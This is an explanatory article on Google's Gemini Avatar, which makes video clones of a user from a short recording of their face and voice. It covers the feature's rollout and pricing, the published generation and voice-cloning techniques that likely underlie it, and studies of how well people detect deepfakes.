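# Google's Gemini Avatar: an AI video clone of the user

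## What Google released, and to whom

Gemini Avatar is a feature of Gemini, Google's AI assistant, that generates videos of the user. An adult records their face and voice once, on a phone, and Google uses the recordings to create and store a personal avatar ("avatar" for short). Google's help page *Create, use & manage your avatar* defines this as "a unique digital version of you". To make a video, the user types "@me" in a request and describes a scene. A few minutes later, they get a short clip in which a figure with their face and voice appears in that scene.

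In *I just used Gemini Avatar to make an AI clone of myself*, Maring (2026) describes a recording that took a couple of minutes, in which he read several series of numbers aloud, looked straight into the camera and turned his head to each side. He then asked for a clip of himself at Google's campus, wearing a T-shirt with his employer's logo and hanging out with the Android figurines. One sample prompt on Google's help pages has the user singing with an orchestra.

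Gemini Omni Flash produces the clips. It is a generative model, a program trained on a very large number of examples to produce new material of the same kind. It is the first in a family of models from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, that generate video from text, images, audio and other video.

The clips are deepfakes, meaning realistic synthetic media that show a real person doing or saying something they did not. The person's consent has little bearing on whether a clip counts as a deepfake, though many people reserve the word for fakes made without it. Consent matters more to whether the deepfake is wrong. If a manager types a message to her team and has her avatar deliver it, the clip is a deepfake even though she agreed to it and means every word, because she never spoke those words to a camera. Wired used the term this way in the title of its launch report, *Google Makes It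 Easy to Deepfake Yourself* (2026).

The owner writes a prompt and gets back a finished clip. Since October, people with whom the owner has shared the avatar can do the same. An avatar acts only when prompted in this way. It does not converse or act on its owner's behalf, so it can't join a meeting or answer a message.

### Products with similar names

Google sells or gives away at least four other things that a reader could mistake for this one.

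One is Likeness, for headsets that run Android XR, Google's operating system for virtual and mixed reality. A person wearing a headset can't usefully point a camera at their own face during a video call, so the other people on the call see a photorealistic stand-in. According to Google's *Create & Manage your Likeness*, the user makes it from a phone scan of their face, and it mirrors their expressions, mouth and head movements during the call. A Likeness therefore needs a live person throughout the call, whereas an avatar needs nobody in front of a camera once the recording is over. Google deletes its copy of a Likeness after the headset has downloaded it, but avatar recordings stay in the user's Google Account.

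Google Vids, the company's video editor for work presentations, has preset presenters, stock characters who narrate a script. Google also calls these "AI avatars". The set, as updated on 17 June, includes both realistic people and 3D cartoons (Google, 2026). Bonggolto (2026), in *Google now lets you try its custom AI avatars*, counted 53 presets, up from 23, and reported that Google had made them free to every account holder in the US. The names are easy to confuse, and the article's own photograph shows the button for Gemini Avatar, a separate product.

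Vids added a more closely related feature, the custom avatar, in November. Mehta (2026), in *Creating your own avatar in Google Vids just got a lot easier*, explains that the user uploads a photo, which Vids then processes and enhances. The result may well look like the user, but making it does not involve the guided recording of face and voice (the enrolment) that defines a personal avatar. Mehta treats the two as separate options.

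Google announced Live Avatar on 24 September. *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Live with Live Avatar* (Chang and Zheng, 2026) presents it as a way to give Gemini's conversational AI a "near real-time visual presence". It is a talking face for a company's customer service agent. *Google's new Gemini Live Avatars* (McNeal, 2026) gives the example of a customer who asks it to check them into a hotel and keeps chatting while it does so, in any of 97 languages. Live Avatar can therefore do both things a personal avatar can't, and it represents the company, not the customer. Only Gemini Enterprise subscribers can deploy it.

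### From app code to general release

The avatar first became public through Android Authority, a news site about phones that takes apart new versions of Google's apps to look for unfinished features. On 4 February, the site's *Gemini could soon offer Apple-like 3D avatars* (2026) reported that the feature was named "Characters". The site guessed, reasonably but wrongly, that it would stand in for people on video calls, as Likeness does. By 24 March the name in the code was "Avatar", and the site's *Gemini could soon digitally clone you into a 3D avatar* (2026) reproduced an interface instruction to type "@me" so that users could add themselves to what they create. The site correctly inferred from this that people would use avatars to put themselves into generated pictures and video.

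YouTube reportedly had a limited version in April for Shorts, its short vertical videos, though this step is the least well documented. A user can use the same avatar in Gemini and Flow, Google's tool for generating and remixing video, but still has to create and manage a YouTube avatar separately, in YouTube.

The official announcement came on 19 May at Google I/O, the company's annual developer conference. Google's *Introducing Gemini Omni* covers avatars in a short passage near the end. Google presented them as initially the only way to make Omni videos with one's own voice. It was still testing speech editing, which changes what a person says in an existing video, and did not release it. The Next Web's *Google launches Gemini Omni Flash* (2026) reported in its headline that Google had held back "avatar mode", but its subheading names speech editing instead, which fits Google's post much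 better.

Reports from that week also fit this. Wired reported on 20 May that Elias Roman, a vice president at Google Labs, had demonstrated an avatar of himself in Flow, and that the Gemini app and YouTube had avatars too. It compared them to the cameos in OpenAI's Sora app, which was defunct by then. In *I Cloned Myself With Gemini's AI Avatar Tool*, also for Wired, Rogers made a series of clips of himself, including one on a surfboard. AInauten's digest of that article, *I Cloned Myself With Gemini’s AI Avatar Tool* (2026), is dated 21 May, so at least some reviewers had working avatars within two days of the announcement.

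Google widened access to the feature in June. On 1 June it posted instructions on X for making an avatar, and on 3 June Android Authority's *Google's wild Gemini tool that creates a talking, moving AI clone* (2026) reported that the feature was "now rolling out widely".

"Widely" needs some unpacking. The June text of Google's *Create and use an avatar in Gemini Apps* set these conditions:

- The user had to be 18 or over.
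- They needed a personal Google Account with a paid Google AI plan. (The cheapest, AI Plus, was enough.)
- Google supported avatars only in English.
- Nobody in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom could have one.

Google had announced Omni Flash for subscribers "globally", but it restricted avatars by location. A subscriber in Dublin could pay for the model and still be unable to make an avatar. European law on biometric data is one possible reason for the restriction. Someone whose only Google account came from their employer could not make an avatar either, wherever they lived.

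Google extended personal avatars to work accounts on 16 July by adding them to Vids. Luk (2026), in *Create, edit and star in videos with two Google Vids updates*, listed AI Pro and Ultra subscribers and business customers as eligible, but not the AI Plus subscribers who already had avatars in the Gemini app. In its notice for administrators, *Cast yourself in AI video clips using your personal avatar* (2026), Google repeated the age, language and regional limits and said the feature would be on by default, so organisations that did not want staff making avatars had to switch it off. The same day, Google (2026) announced on X that avatars now worked in its image generator, Nano Banana, so users no longer had to upload a new selfie for every picture.

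Up to this point, users could use only their own avatars. Android Authority's *Gemini could make avatars even better* (2026) confirmed that limit on 8 July and reported hints of sharing in the app's code. On 30 October, *Google makes Gemini’s AI avatars social* (Priyadarshini, 2026) reported that friends could now let each other use their avatars and tag one another in prompts for group pictures and videos.

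Google's most recent step was to offer custom avatars in Vids free to people with personal accounts. It announced the change at the beginning of November. McNeal (2026), in *Google Vids now lets you create a personal avatar at no cost*, reports that Google postponed the rollout a day later without giving a reason or a new date. The free version went live on 17 November.

### Who still has to pay

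In June, Google's help page listed a paid plan as a requirement for creating an avatar and, in a separate tip, for making a video with it. By October, Google had dropped the plan from the requirements for creating an avatar. It had also added images and sharing to the page but left the language and regional limits unchanged.

That change alone would let a free user own an avatar without necessarily being able to make videos with it. The evidence that free users can make those videos is weaker. Google's *Generate videos with Gemini Apps*, as it stood in August, lists signing in as the only requirement and explains how to call up an avatar without mentioning a plan. That suggests free accounts could already make avatar videos in the Gemini app by then, but it is weak evidence, because the page may have left out a condition that still applied.

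In August, Google gave people without a subscription 50 credits a day in Flow, which charges for video in credits. They could spend them only on Veo, an older video model. By late November, Google had opened Omni Flash 1.2, the current version of Omni, to all users. Non-subscribers still had 50 credits a day, and Google warned that they may be unable to generate video between roughly 2 and 5 p.m. UTC, when demand peaks.

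As of early December 2026, an adult in a supported country can create a personal avatar and use it in Vids for free. They can also run the model behind it for free in Flow, within the daily allowance. In the Gemini app, users with free accounts can create the avatar and probably use it in video. The word "Anyone" in the title of Google's November post about Vids (Google, 2026) somewhat overstates the availability, since McNeal's report of the change mentions a new price but no new countries.

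Some people may have had avatars on YouTube without paying, even at launch. Google offered Omni Flash at no cost in YouTube Shorts and the YouTube Create app from launch week, and Wired listed YouTube among the places where avatars were available.

### Prices, clip length and caps

A subscriber pays by the month and then faces two separate limits, one in Flow and one in the Gemini app.

| Plan | Price per month | Flow credits per month | Gemini app limit |
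| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | $0 | none | standard |
| AI Plus | $7.99 | 200 | 2 × standard |
| AI Pro | $19.99 | 1,000 | 4 × standard |
| AI Ultra, lower tier | $100 | 10,000 | 5 × AI Pro |
| AI Ultra, upper tier | $200 | 25,000 | 20 × AI Pro |

The AI Plus price dates from March and comes from Zenken's *Gemini Usage Limits Explained* (2026). The AI Pro price comes from a list Google published before I/O, which showed Ultra as a single plan at $249.99. By late November, everyone, with or without a subscription, also received the 50 daily credits, which expire if unused.

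At launch, Omni clips could last at most ten seconds, and that was still the limit in Flow in August. By late November, subscribers could generate 15 seconds at once and extend an existing clip by three to ten seconds at a time, while free users were still limited to ten seconds.

How much video does a plan buy? Take AI Pro, with 1,000 credits, at the prices that Google listed in August. Editing an existing video cost 40 credits, so a month's credits covered

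1,000 ÷ 40 = 25 edits.

A new ten-second clip cost 30 credits, which allows 33 clips, or five and a half minutes of footage, with 10 credits left over. In practice the user ends up with less, because Google charges for every video generated, including those the user discards. A single request in Flow can generate two videos, so those 25 edits might come from only a dozen or so requests.

Omni Flash 1.2 is priced differently, by the second. Each second costs 3 credits at 720p (ordinary high definition) or 1 credit at the much coarser 360p, and each second past the tenth costs double. A ten-second clip at 720p therefore still costs 30 credits, but a 15-second one costs 60, so 1,000 credits buy 16 of the longer clips. The free allowance covers one ten-second clip a day at 720p, with 20 credits left over, or five at 360p.

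The Gemini app has no such price list. Since 17 May, Google has measured use of the app by the computing power each request takes. The allowance refreshes every five hours until the user reaches a weekly limit, and making video uses it up faster than ordinary chat. Google gives each plan's allowance as a multiple of a "standard" limit but doesn't say how many clips that covers, so subscribers can't work out in advance how many avatar videos they are paying for.

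In the first weeks, users could sometimes make very few videos. Rogers, on the $20 plan, ran out of quota after a few prompts, according to AI Directory's summary of his test. Part of the cause may have been a bug that let one or two Omni videos use up a user's entire quota. Josh Woodward, a Google vice president, acknowledged the bug, as The Decoder's *Google fixes several bugs in Gemini usage limits* reported. Google fixed it and doubled the number of Omni videos for Ultra subscribers.

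## How a short recording becomes a video of you

Google has published an outline of the model behind the avatar but very little about the avatar itself. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (2026), a short fact sheet for developers, describes Omni Flash as a transformer that outputs video with sound. A transformer is a neural network that splits its input into small pieces, called tokens, and repeatedly updates each token using information from the others. This exchange of information, called attention, lets a token that will become part of a mouth draw on a word in the prompt or a photograph of the same mouth.

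Google DeepMind trained the model on audio, video, images and text. It captioned the audio and video at several levels of detail, filtered the videos for quality, safety and compliance, and removed videos with duplicate content.

The word "transformer" names a type of network but doesn't specify how that network produces a video. The May card gives no parameter count (the number of adjustable values in the network) and does not mention avatars. The Next Web pointed out in launch week that Google had not explained how Omni's architecture relates to that of the older Veo 3. Google also has not said whether it stores an avatar as the original recordings, a numerical summary of them, or something else.

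The mechanism described below is therefore that of published systems which do the same job. Google's own design may differ at any step.

### Test results so far

In May, Google DeepMind put off publishing evaluations of Omni Flash until developers had access to it, which happened on 30 June. *Google Pairs Nano Banana Update With Video API*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, summarises the results. Google's human raters preferred Omni Flash to its competitors on 504 video-editing examples and on the 1,003 prompts of MovieGenBench, a public test set from Meta. On the 355 examples of VBench I2V, which tests how well models animate a still image, it tied for first place with Grok-Imagine-Video and Kling.

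Omni Flash ranks in roughly the same place in public votes. Arena.ai, where visitors compare the output of two models and pick the better one, ranked it first for generating video and second for editing it. In August it was third on Artificial Analysis' *Image to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)* with a score of 1182, behind ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 (1191) and MiniMax H3 (1184). The scores use Elo, a system borrowed from chess in which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. With a nine-point lead, voters would prefer the leader about 51% of the time, so the top three were practically level.

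These results are weak evidence about avatars, because people can vote for the better of two clips without knowing what the person in them looks like in real life. A clip could win even if it showed a convincing stranger. The task closest to making an avatar is "reference to video", in which the model receives pictures of a particular person or object and has to put them into a new scene. Google DeepMind claims "exceptional results" on this task, but the DeepLearning.AI summary has no score for it.

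The model has also changed since those tests. Google DeepMind's index of fact sheets, *Model cards*, dates the current Omni Flash card to 27 August and the Omni 1.2 Flash card to 5 November. Nangia (2026), in *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash*, announced that the newer model has "stronger consistency" and costs 30% less.

### Compressing the video

A video is a very long list of numbers. According to Google's *Gemini Omni Flash*, a page for developers, Omni 1.1 produced clips of three to ten seconds at 24 frames a second. A ten-second clip at 1280 by 720 pixels has 240 frames, and every pixel needs three values, for red, green and blue:

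1,280 × 720 × 3 × 240 = 663,552,000 values

Generating 664 million values directly would be wasteful, since most of them are predictable from their neighbours. For example, the wall behind a speaker hardly changes in ten seconds. Video generators therefore use a pair of networks called an autoencoder. The encoder compresses a video into a much smaller set of numbers, called latents, and the decoder turns latents back into video. Engineers train the two together until the decoder's output closely matches the original video.

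If the encoder uses the same ratios as Wan, an open video model that Alibaba published in 2025, it shrinks the picture by a factor of 8 in height and in width and merges every 4 frames into one time step. Each resulting cell would then hold 16 numbers ("channels") in place of the 768 colour values in a block of 8 × 8 × 4 pixels.

| Stage | Dimensions | Size |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pixels | 1,280 × 720, 3 colours, 240 frames | 663,552,000 values |
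| Latents | 160 × 90, 16 channels, 60 time steps | 13,824,000 values |
| Tokens | 80 × 45, 60 time steps | 216,000 tokens |

The latents are 48 times smaller than the video. The last row comes from grouping the cells two by two, as Wan also does, into the tokens the transformer processes.

Even 216,000 tokens are a lot, because full attention compares every token with every other one, which makes about 47 billion pairs in each layer of the network. A 15-second clip has 1.5 times as many tokens but 2.25 times as many pairs. This growth is one reason generators produce short clips, and it fits The Next Web's description of Omni's original ten-second cap as a deployment choice rather than a limit of the model. It may also partly explain why Google charges double for every second past the tenth.

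Google bills developers for 5,792 tokens per second of 720p Omni video, and Google Cloud's *Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash Preview* gives a maximum output of 57,920 tokens, exactly ten seconds' worth. If the network really works on these tokens, Omni packs video nearly four times more tightly than the example above, but they could be just an accounting unit.

### Turning the recording into conditions

A generator needs inputs to steer it, called conditions. One is the prompt. A text encoder turns its words into lists of numbers, and attention carries information from them into the video tokens. Reference conditioning adds pictures or recordings of a particular person so that the output keeps that person's identity.

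Published systems feed in a face in two main ways. One uses a face-recognition network, which reduces a photograph to a list of numbers (often 512 of them) called an embedding. Training makes these lists similar for photographs of the same person and dissimilar for photographs of different people. The embedding therefore usefully leaves out much of the lighting and clothing. It also tends to leave out the haircut and freckles, because the network has to recognize people even after these change, so a video made from the embedding alone can look like the person's sibling.

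The other way is to run the reference frames through the video encoder and place their tokens next to those of the video being made. The model can then use attention to look up any detail in them. In the example above, a 720p frame takes 3,600 tokens, so five reference frames make the whole input only about 8% longer. But this method keeps everything in the frame, including the shirt the person was wearing.

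Many systems combine the two. ConsisID (Yuan et al., *Identity-Preserving Text-to-Video Generation by Frequency Decomposition*, 2025) separates the coarse structure of a face, such as its outline and proportions, from fine details that distinguish one person from another, and feeds them into different parts of the network.

Omni accepts images and video as references. According to Google Cloud's documentation, a prompt can include up to ten images, and Google's *Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash lets you build with more control* describes adding up to three seconds of video to keep a character consistent. In one of Google's examples, the user combines three clips of dancers with pictures of a dog, an octopus and a bear, and asks for each animal to perform one of the dances. Typing "@me" could work similarly, with the app attaching stored frames of the user to the request.

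This would also explain why the user has to turn their head during enrolment. A front-facing photograph shows little about the length of the nose or the shape of the ears. Without side views, the model has to infer both when the figure in the video turns its head.

### From noise to video

The generator starts with random numbers and gradually turns them into latents. One of the most widely used ways to train recent video models to do this is flow matching, which has fairly simple mathematics.

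Take the latents of a real training video, x₁, and an equally long list of random numbers, x₀. Mix them in a proportion set by t, a number between 0 and 1:

xₜ = (1 − t) x₀ + t x₁

At t = 0 the mixture is pure noise and at t = 1 it is the video. In between, it moves along a straight line at a constant velocity, x₁ − x₀. The network receives the mixture and has to work out the velocity. Training adjusts the network to make this quantity as small as possible:

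L = E ‖ v(xₜ, t, c) − (x₁ − x₀) ‖²

Here L is the loss, the score that training is meant to reduce. The network's estimate of the velocity, v(xₜ, t, c), depends on the mixture xₜ, t and the conditions c (the prompt, the face frames and the voice sample). The double bars with the small 2 mean squaring the error in each number and adding up the results, across all 13.8 million latents in the example. E is the average over many training videos, draws of noise and values of t.

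Suppose the true latent is a single number, 1.2, and the noise is −0.4. The velocity is 1.6, and halfway along, at t = 0.5, the mixture is 0.4. Given 0.4, the network should output 1.6. But other combinations of video and noise also produce 0.4 at that point, so the output with the lowest expected error is the average velocity over all of them. The conditions c narrow down which videos are likely. If c contains frames of a man with a broken nose, most of the videos that fit show men with broken noses, and the average shifts toward the velocities for those videos.

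To make a new video, the system has no x₁ to aim at. It draws fresh noise, asks the network for a velocity, takes a small step of size h in that direction, and asks again:

xₜ₊ₕ = xₜ + h · v(xₜ, t, c)

With h = 1/50, getting from noise to finished latents takes 50 steps. The early steps mostly settle the layout of the scene, such as where the person stands and how the camera moves, while skin and hair take shape late. The decoder then converts the latents into the frames of the user's clip. Google's clips also contain an invisible watermark.

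Followed literally, this procedure tends to produce videos that respect the conditions only loosely. The usual remedy is classifier-free guidance. During training, engineers leave out the conditions in a fraction of the examples, so that the same network also learns to guess without them. At each step of generation, the system then makes both guesses and exaggerates the difference:

v̂ = v(xₜ, t, ∅) + w [ v(xₜ, t, c) − v(xₜ, t, ∅) ]

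The symbol ∅ stands for "no conditions", w is the guidance weight, and v̂ is the velocity the system uses. If the guess for one latent is 0.2 without the conditions and 0.5 with them, a weight of 1 gives 0.5, the ordinary conditioned guess. A weight of 3 gives 0.2 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.1, well above 0.5.

A designer can weight the face references and the prompt separately. If the references have too little weight, the clip shows a lookalike instead of the user. If they have too much, the clip starts to reproduce the recording, including the stare into the camera, whatever scene the user asked for.

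### Keeping the same face, and measuring it

In the scheme above, the network works on all 60 time steps of the clip at once. A generator that made each frame separately would give the person a slightly different face 24 times a second. Here, attention connects the face at the start to the face at the end, and the reference tokens stay the same throughout, so the network has the same picture of the person at every time step.

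Researchers usually check the result by computing embeddings of the generated face and the real one with a face-recognition network and comparing them by cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The two embeddings are a and b. The dot product, a · b, is found by multiplying each number in a by the number in the same position in b and adding up the products. ‖a‖ is the length of a, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers, and ‖b‖ is the length of b. Dividing a · b by ‖a‖ × ‖b‖ gives a score between −1 and 1, and a higher score means the embeddings are more alike. For a = (3, 4) and b = (4, 3), the score is (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. For (3, 4) and (−4, 3), it is 0. The same formula compares voices, using embeddings from a network trained to tell speakers apart.

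Each recognition network needs its own threshold for counting two faces as the same person, so a similarity score of 0.6 in one paper and 0.7 in another may not be comparable. Averages over a clip can also mislead. If a face scores 0.8 for nine seconds and 0.2 for one, the average is 0.74, which looks acceptable even though the clip shows somebody else for a second.

A system can also get a high similarity score by producing a useless video in which the figure keeps the exact pose and expression of the reference photograph. For that reason, papers on identity-preserving video usually report similarity along with how closely the clip follows the prompt and how much it moves. The embedding was also built to ignore some of the things friends notice, such as a habitual half-smile.

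### Giving the figure a voice

Voice cloning used to require hours of studio recordings from one speaker. Zero-shot voice cloning imitates a speaker from only a short sample, without training the model on that speaker. Microsoft's VALL-E showed in 2023 that three seconds of speech could be enough for a recognisable imitation.

F5-TTS, which Chen and colleagues published in 2024, shows one way this can work, using the same flow matching as the video generators. In training, the researchers blank out part of a recording and give the network the remaining sound and the full transcript. The network has to fill the gap, and the easiest way to do that well is to continue in the same voice, with the same accent and room echo. To clone someone's voice, the user supplies a sample of their speech with its transcript, adds the new sentence to the transcript, and leaves the audio for that sentence blank.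 The network then fills in the missing audio as it did in training.

At enrolment the user reads numbers aloud, so Google knows the transcript in advance, but the recording is a fairly limited sample of English. The words from "zero" to "nine" contain no p, b or m, the sounds for which the lips close completely. If the user reads only single digits, the model gets no audio or video of them making these sounds, and has to infer how they say "maybe" from how similar speakers say it. It has to infer how they laugh, shout and sing in the same way.

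The lips then have to match the speech. Some systems generate the speech first, then generate video to fit it. Others generate sound and picture together, using attention between the two to keep lip movements in time with the sound. Gerstenhaber (2026), in *Bringing speed and strong cost performance to the market*, wrote that Omni Flash "natively generates audio with every video output". That suggests the joint approach, but "natively" could also describe other approaches.

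Viewers notice a mismatch between lips and sound when the sound comes about 45 milliseconds early or about 125 milliseconds late, according to the International Telecommunication Union's guidance for broadcasters. One frame at 24 frames a second lasts 42 milliseconds. In the worked example, each time step of the latents covers four frames, or 167 milliseconds, and the lips typically close for less time than that to make a p or a b. The lips can therefore shut and open again within a single time step, and the decoder has to reconstruct the movement from the 16 numbers in each cell. Lip-sync was among the things Google said it had improved in November, according to *Google announces Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (Oberoi, 2026).

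Developers had less access to the model's voice features than avatar owners did. The May card lists audio among Omni's inputs, and in June Gerstenhaber promised that audio references would come soon, but Google Cloud's page on Omni 1.1 lists audio input as unsupported.

### Why enrolment takes minutes

An older way to make a generator depict a particular person is to train the model further on images of them, which engineers call fine-tuning. DreamBooth, a method that Ruiz and colleagues at Google published in 2022, did this for still images. The user supplied three to five photographs of a person or pet, and the system trained the model on them until it associated a rare word in the prompt with that subject.

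Fine-tuning changes the network's parameters, so every person needs their own training run and their own file of changes. One way to shrink the file is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original parameters alone and learns a compact correction to each table of them. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096, which holds 16.8 million parameters, a typical correction is two strips of 4,096 by 16, or 131,072 numbers, under 1% of the original. But a large model has hundreds of such tables, so each person's file still holds tens of millions of numbers, and the company has to load the right file whenever somebody makes a video.

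In reference conditioning, developers do the compute-intensive training once, before any user enrols. They train the network on an enormous number of examples in which it receives pictures of a person and has to produce a video of that person. The network learns the general skill of carrying an identity over from references to a scene. A new user's face is then another input, like a new prompt. Enrolment records, checks and saves that input, and the model's parameters stay the same for everybody.

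With enough material, fine-tuning can pick up details that a handful of frames don't contain, such as how someone's face creases when they laugh. A film studio making a digital double of one actor might well choose it, but the cost per person would be hard to justify for a feature open to anyone with a phone.

The avatar's behaviour suggests fairly strongly that Google uses reference conditioning rather than fine-tuning. Since July, the same avatar has worked in Nano Banana, a different model from Omni. A set of recordings works with any model that accepts references, whereas a file of corrections to one model's parameters is useless in another. Since October, friends have also been able to appear together in one clip. With references, the app can add a second set of frames to the request, but combining two people's fine-tuned corrections tends to blend their features. This evidence doesn't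 rule out some training for each user.

### Where such clips go wrong

In the May card, Google DeepMind listed three remaining weaknesses of Omni Flash: consistency across a series of edits, scenes with complex motion, and accurate text. The first two affect avatars most, and both result from how these systems work.

A person's likeness drifts when the model has to rely on its own output. The model lengthens a video by continuing from the end of an existing clip. Google's earlier models used only the final second, so if the person had turned away by then, the model had no footage of the face to work from. Omni 1.1 uses up to ten seconds and lets developers extend a video to 40 seconds. Using more footage helps, but the last ten seconds of a 40-second video continue from footage that was itself a continuation. If the jaw has become slightly wider by then, the model cannot detect the error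 from that footage. Supplying the original recordings again at every extension would give the model a reference for correcting it.

Repeated edits have the same weakness, since each starts from the result of the one before. Google's developer interface at first allowed up to three edits in a row, according to the DeepLearning.AI article. Oberoi quotes Google as promising "less visual drift or morphing across motion and camera transitions" in Omni 1.2, but the promise includes no figure.

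Models copy clothes because of how they are trained. The simplest way to build training examples is to take a reference frame and the target video from the same recording. The person wears the same shirt in both, so a network that copies the shirt lowers its loss, and it learns to treat the shirt as part of the person. It can learn to copy the lighting and facial expression in the same way. ByteDance addressed this in Phantom, a 2025 model, by pairing references with different footage of the same subject, so that copying no longer helped. Cropping the references tightly around the face also helps. A cruder fix is for users to name the clothes in the prompt.

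Complex motion is difficult for several reasons. Generators of this kind usually have no skeleton or 3D model of the body that would restrict an elbow to bending one way. They have only learned what usually happens in videos, and far more footage shows people talking than doing cartwheels. Merging four frames into one time step also blurs fast movement. When a hand passes in front of the face, or the person spins around, the model has to generate the face again when it reappears, and it can look slightly different.

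The avatar is also limited by enrolment, which records the user's face and voice but not their legs, height or walk. When Rogers had himself put on a surfboard, the model had to invent most of his body, presumably from his face, his shoulders and whatever he wrote in the prompt. A friend might recognise the face but notice that the posture is wrong.

Wide shots make a person's likeness harder to preserve even when nothing moves. A head that takes up a tenth of the picture's height is 72 pixels tall at 720p and 36 at 360p. Compression reduces the 72 pixels to 9 cells, or between four and five tokens, from top to bottom, which must hold everything that distinguishes this person from others of the same age and colouring. Switching to 4K doesn't necessarily restore the likeness, because Omni 1.1 produces 4K by upscaling. A 4K frame has nine times as many pixels as a 720p one, so the software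 has to estimate most of them, and the sharp, plausible pores it adds to a face may not match the person's own.

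## How convincing the clone is

An avatar clip can look and sound like the user, pass for real footage, and convince someone who knows the user that the event took place, but a clip may do some of these and not others. For example, a clip of the user singing with an orchestra may not fool friends who have heard the user sing, even if the likeness is perfect. Strangers may all be fooled by a clip in which the face has drifted toward a lookalike's. To deceive a spouse, a clip needs a close likeness, realistic footage and a believable event.

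Most of the direct evidence on Gemini Avatar comes from journalists who made a few clips of themselves. Researchers have run much larger tests of how well people spot synthetic faces, voices and video, but those tests used other companies' models or older ones from Google.

### What reviewers made

Reviewers agreed most about resemblance. In *Going hands-on with Google's new Gemini Omni AI avatar feature*, Payne (20 May 2026) described asking for a clip of himself explaining how easy it is to make an avatar, with a penthouse view of the Chicago skyline behind him. He thought the lip-sync and small facial movements were "shockingly good" for so little source material, and he recognised his own vocal inflections in sentences he had never spoken. He said the result wasn't perfect but didn't name a fault.

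Adamya Sharma of Android Authority wrote in June that her avatar's face and voice "could easily fool someone who doesn't know me very well". She could tell it was AI, but expected that most of her acquaintances wouldn't notice. She didn't publish the prompt, so readers can't judge how demanding the scene was. Maring found the figure in his Google campus clip "shockingly similar" to him, and thought the voice sounded like his too. The clip still looked like AI to him, but he wasn't sure his mother could tell.

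All three report a strong likeness, and the two who comment on realism could see that the clip was AI-generated. Their claims about other viewers are guesses, since none of them describes testing a clip on an acquaintance or a parent.

Owners are also unreliable judges of their own likeness. People hear their own voice partly through the skull, so even a faithful recording sounds slightly wrong to them, and they know their face mainly from mirrors, which flip it. They can also overrate their looks. In 2008 the psychologists Nicholas Epley and Erin Whitchurch blended photographs of participants with more attractive faces, and found that participants tended to pick an enhanced version out of a line-up as their own. Sharma called her avatar "a very polished digital clone", and a little polish could please the owner but look wrong to a sibling.

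Rogers's clips for Wired included a dinosaur-themed birthday song and a scene of surfing in denim. Playful scenes like these are a much better test of whether the clone resembles Rogers than of whether the video looks real, because viewers have little reason to ask whether the events happened.

One Omni clip did fool somebody close to the person in it, though it wasn't an avatar clip. Johnson (2026), in *Google's new anything-to-anything AI model is wild*, a review for The Verge, began with an ordinary selfie video in which she kept a neutral expression. She uploaded it and prompted Omni to show her eating a plate of spaghetti, sitting in an aeroplane seat, and biting into a baguette in front of the Eiffel Tower. (The upload route involves no enrolment, which matters for identity checks.)

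Johnson showed the spaghetti clip to her husband. He knew she was testing an AI video tool, but she didn't tell him which parts of the scene were AI-generated. He believed she had sat in front of a camera eating pasta, and only a bowl he didn't recognise seemed off to him.

This test is limited evidence of how convincing avatars are. Her husband was hard to fool because he had seen her almost every day for ten years and had some warning. But Omni started with real footage of her, and it is unclear how much of it survived in the finished clip, whereas an avatar clip has to generate the person and the whole scene. He also concluded only that the eating was real, not that the video was untouched. PetaPixel's *Google's New Gemini Omni AI Video Model Can Do Crazy Things* (2026) reports that a deepfake "convinced her husband" but leaves out that he knew about the test.

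Johnson's other clips had more visible faults. The clink of the fork against the bowl sounded a little too manufactured, and the same woman appeared twice in the background of the aeroplane scene. A couple of the Eiffel Tower clips looked slightly cartoonish, but another was good enough that a viewer might need to watch it several times. In one, the figure turned her head and revealed a ponytail, so Johnson knew it wasn't her, but she doubted anyone else would notice.

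Her results varied a lot, and she paid for the variety: about 20 clips, some with edits, used up 855 of her 1,000 monthly credits. Someone who wants to deceive has the same option of trying again and keeping the best clip. Suppose only one clip in five has no visible fault. The chance of getting at least one such clip in ten attempts is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89

A patient user can generate several clips and keep the most convincing one, so a test that shows viewers a random sample understates how convincing the clone can be. These reviews date from May and June and describe the first version of Omni Flash. The version that Nangia announced in November may make fewer errors, but its longer clips give viewers more time to notice one.

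### Faces and videos of strangers

A computer scientist who studies deepfakes wrote in Fortune (2025) that ordinary people could no longer tell synthetic media from real recordings. This is nearly true for still pictures of faces. *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (2026) reviews nine studies of how well people recognise photorealistic fake faces, and in many of them untrained participants did about as well as chance.

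Kramer, Jones and colleagues (2025) found even lower accuracy in *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*. They used ChatGPT to generate an invented person to match each of 96 real photographs in sex, ethnicity, lighting and background. Then 110 people judged a mixture of real and invented faces, one at a time and without a time limit. They were right 43% of the time, significantly below the 50% expected from guessing.

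Scoring below chance means that participants noticed a difference between the real and fake faces but tended to mistake one for the other. The researchers estimate that a typical participant judged real photographs to be real 62% of the time and invented faces to be real 80% of the time. The fakes looked more real than the photographs even after the researchers matched their colour, contrast and blur.

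People are better at telling synthetic pictures from real ones when the pictures show more than a face. *What you see is not what you get anymore* describes an earlier study in which 50,444 people judged pictures that included full-figure shots and group scenes. They recognised 76% of the synthetic images and 74% of the real ones. A larger scene probably gives the generator more chances to make mistakes, such as in hands or background objects. The paper also describes an experiment in which participants' accuracy on faces rose from 48% to 59% after they saw training material that pointed out typical flaws.

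The closest match to an avatar clip is in *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether people could tell real videos from AI-generated ones. The test used 271 real clips of one person talking to a camera, at a podium or in a studio, along with clips of similar scenes generated by seven AI models. An estimated 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, watched a selection. Each clip was silent and five seconds long, and viewers could replay it up to ten times. They correctly identified 76.0% of the real clips as real and 52.6% of the fakes as fake.

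Shykula and colleagues describe 52.6% as barely above chance, which undersells the volunteers. People who can't tell the difference will call fakes fake exactly as often as they call real clips fake. Here they wrongly doubted 24% of the real clips, so 24% is the score to expect from viewers who see no difference, and they caught more than twice that share of the fakes. Averaging the two success rates gives a fairer figure:

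(52.6 + 76.0) / 2 = 64.3%

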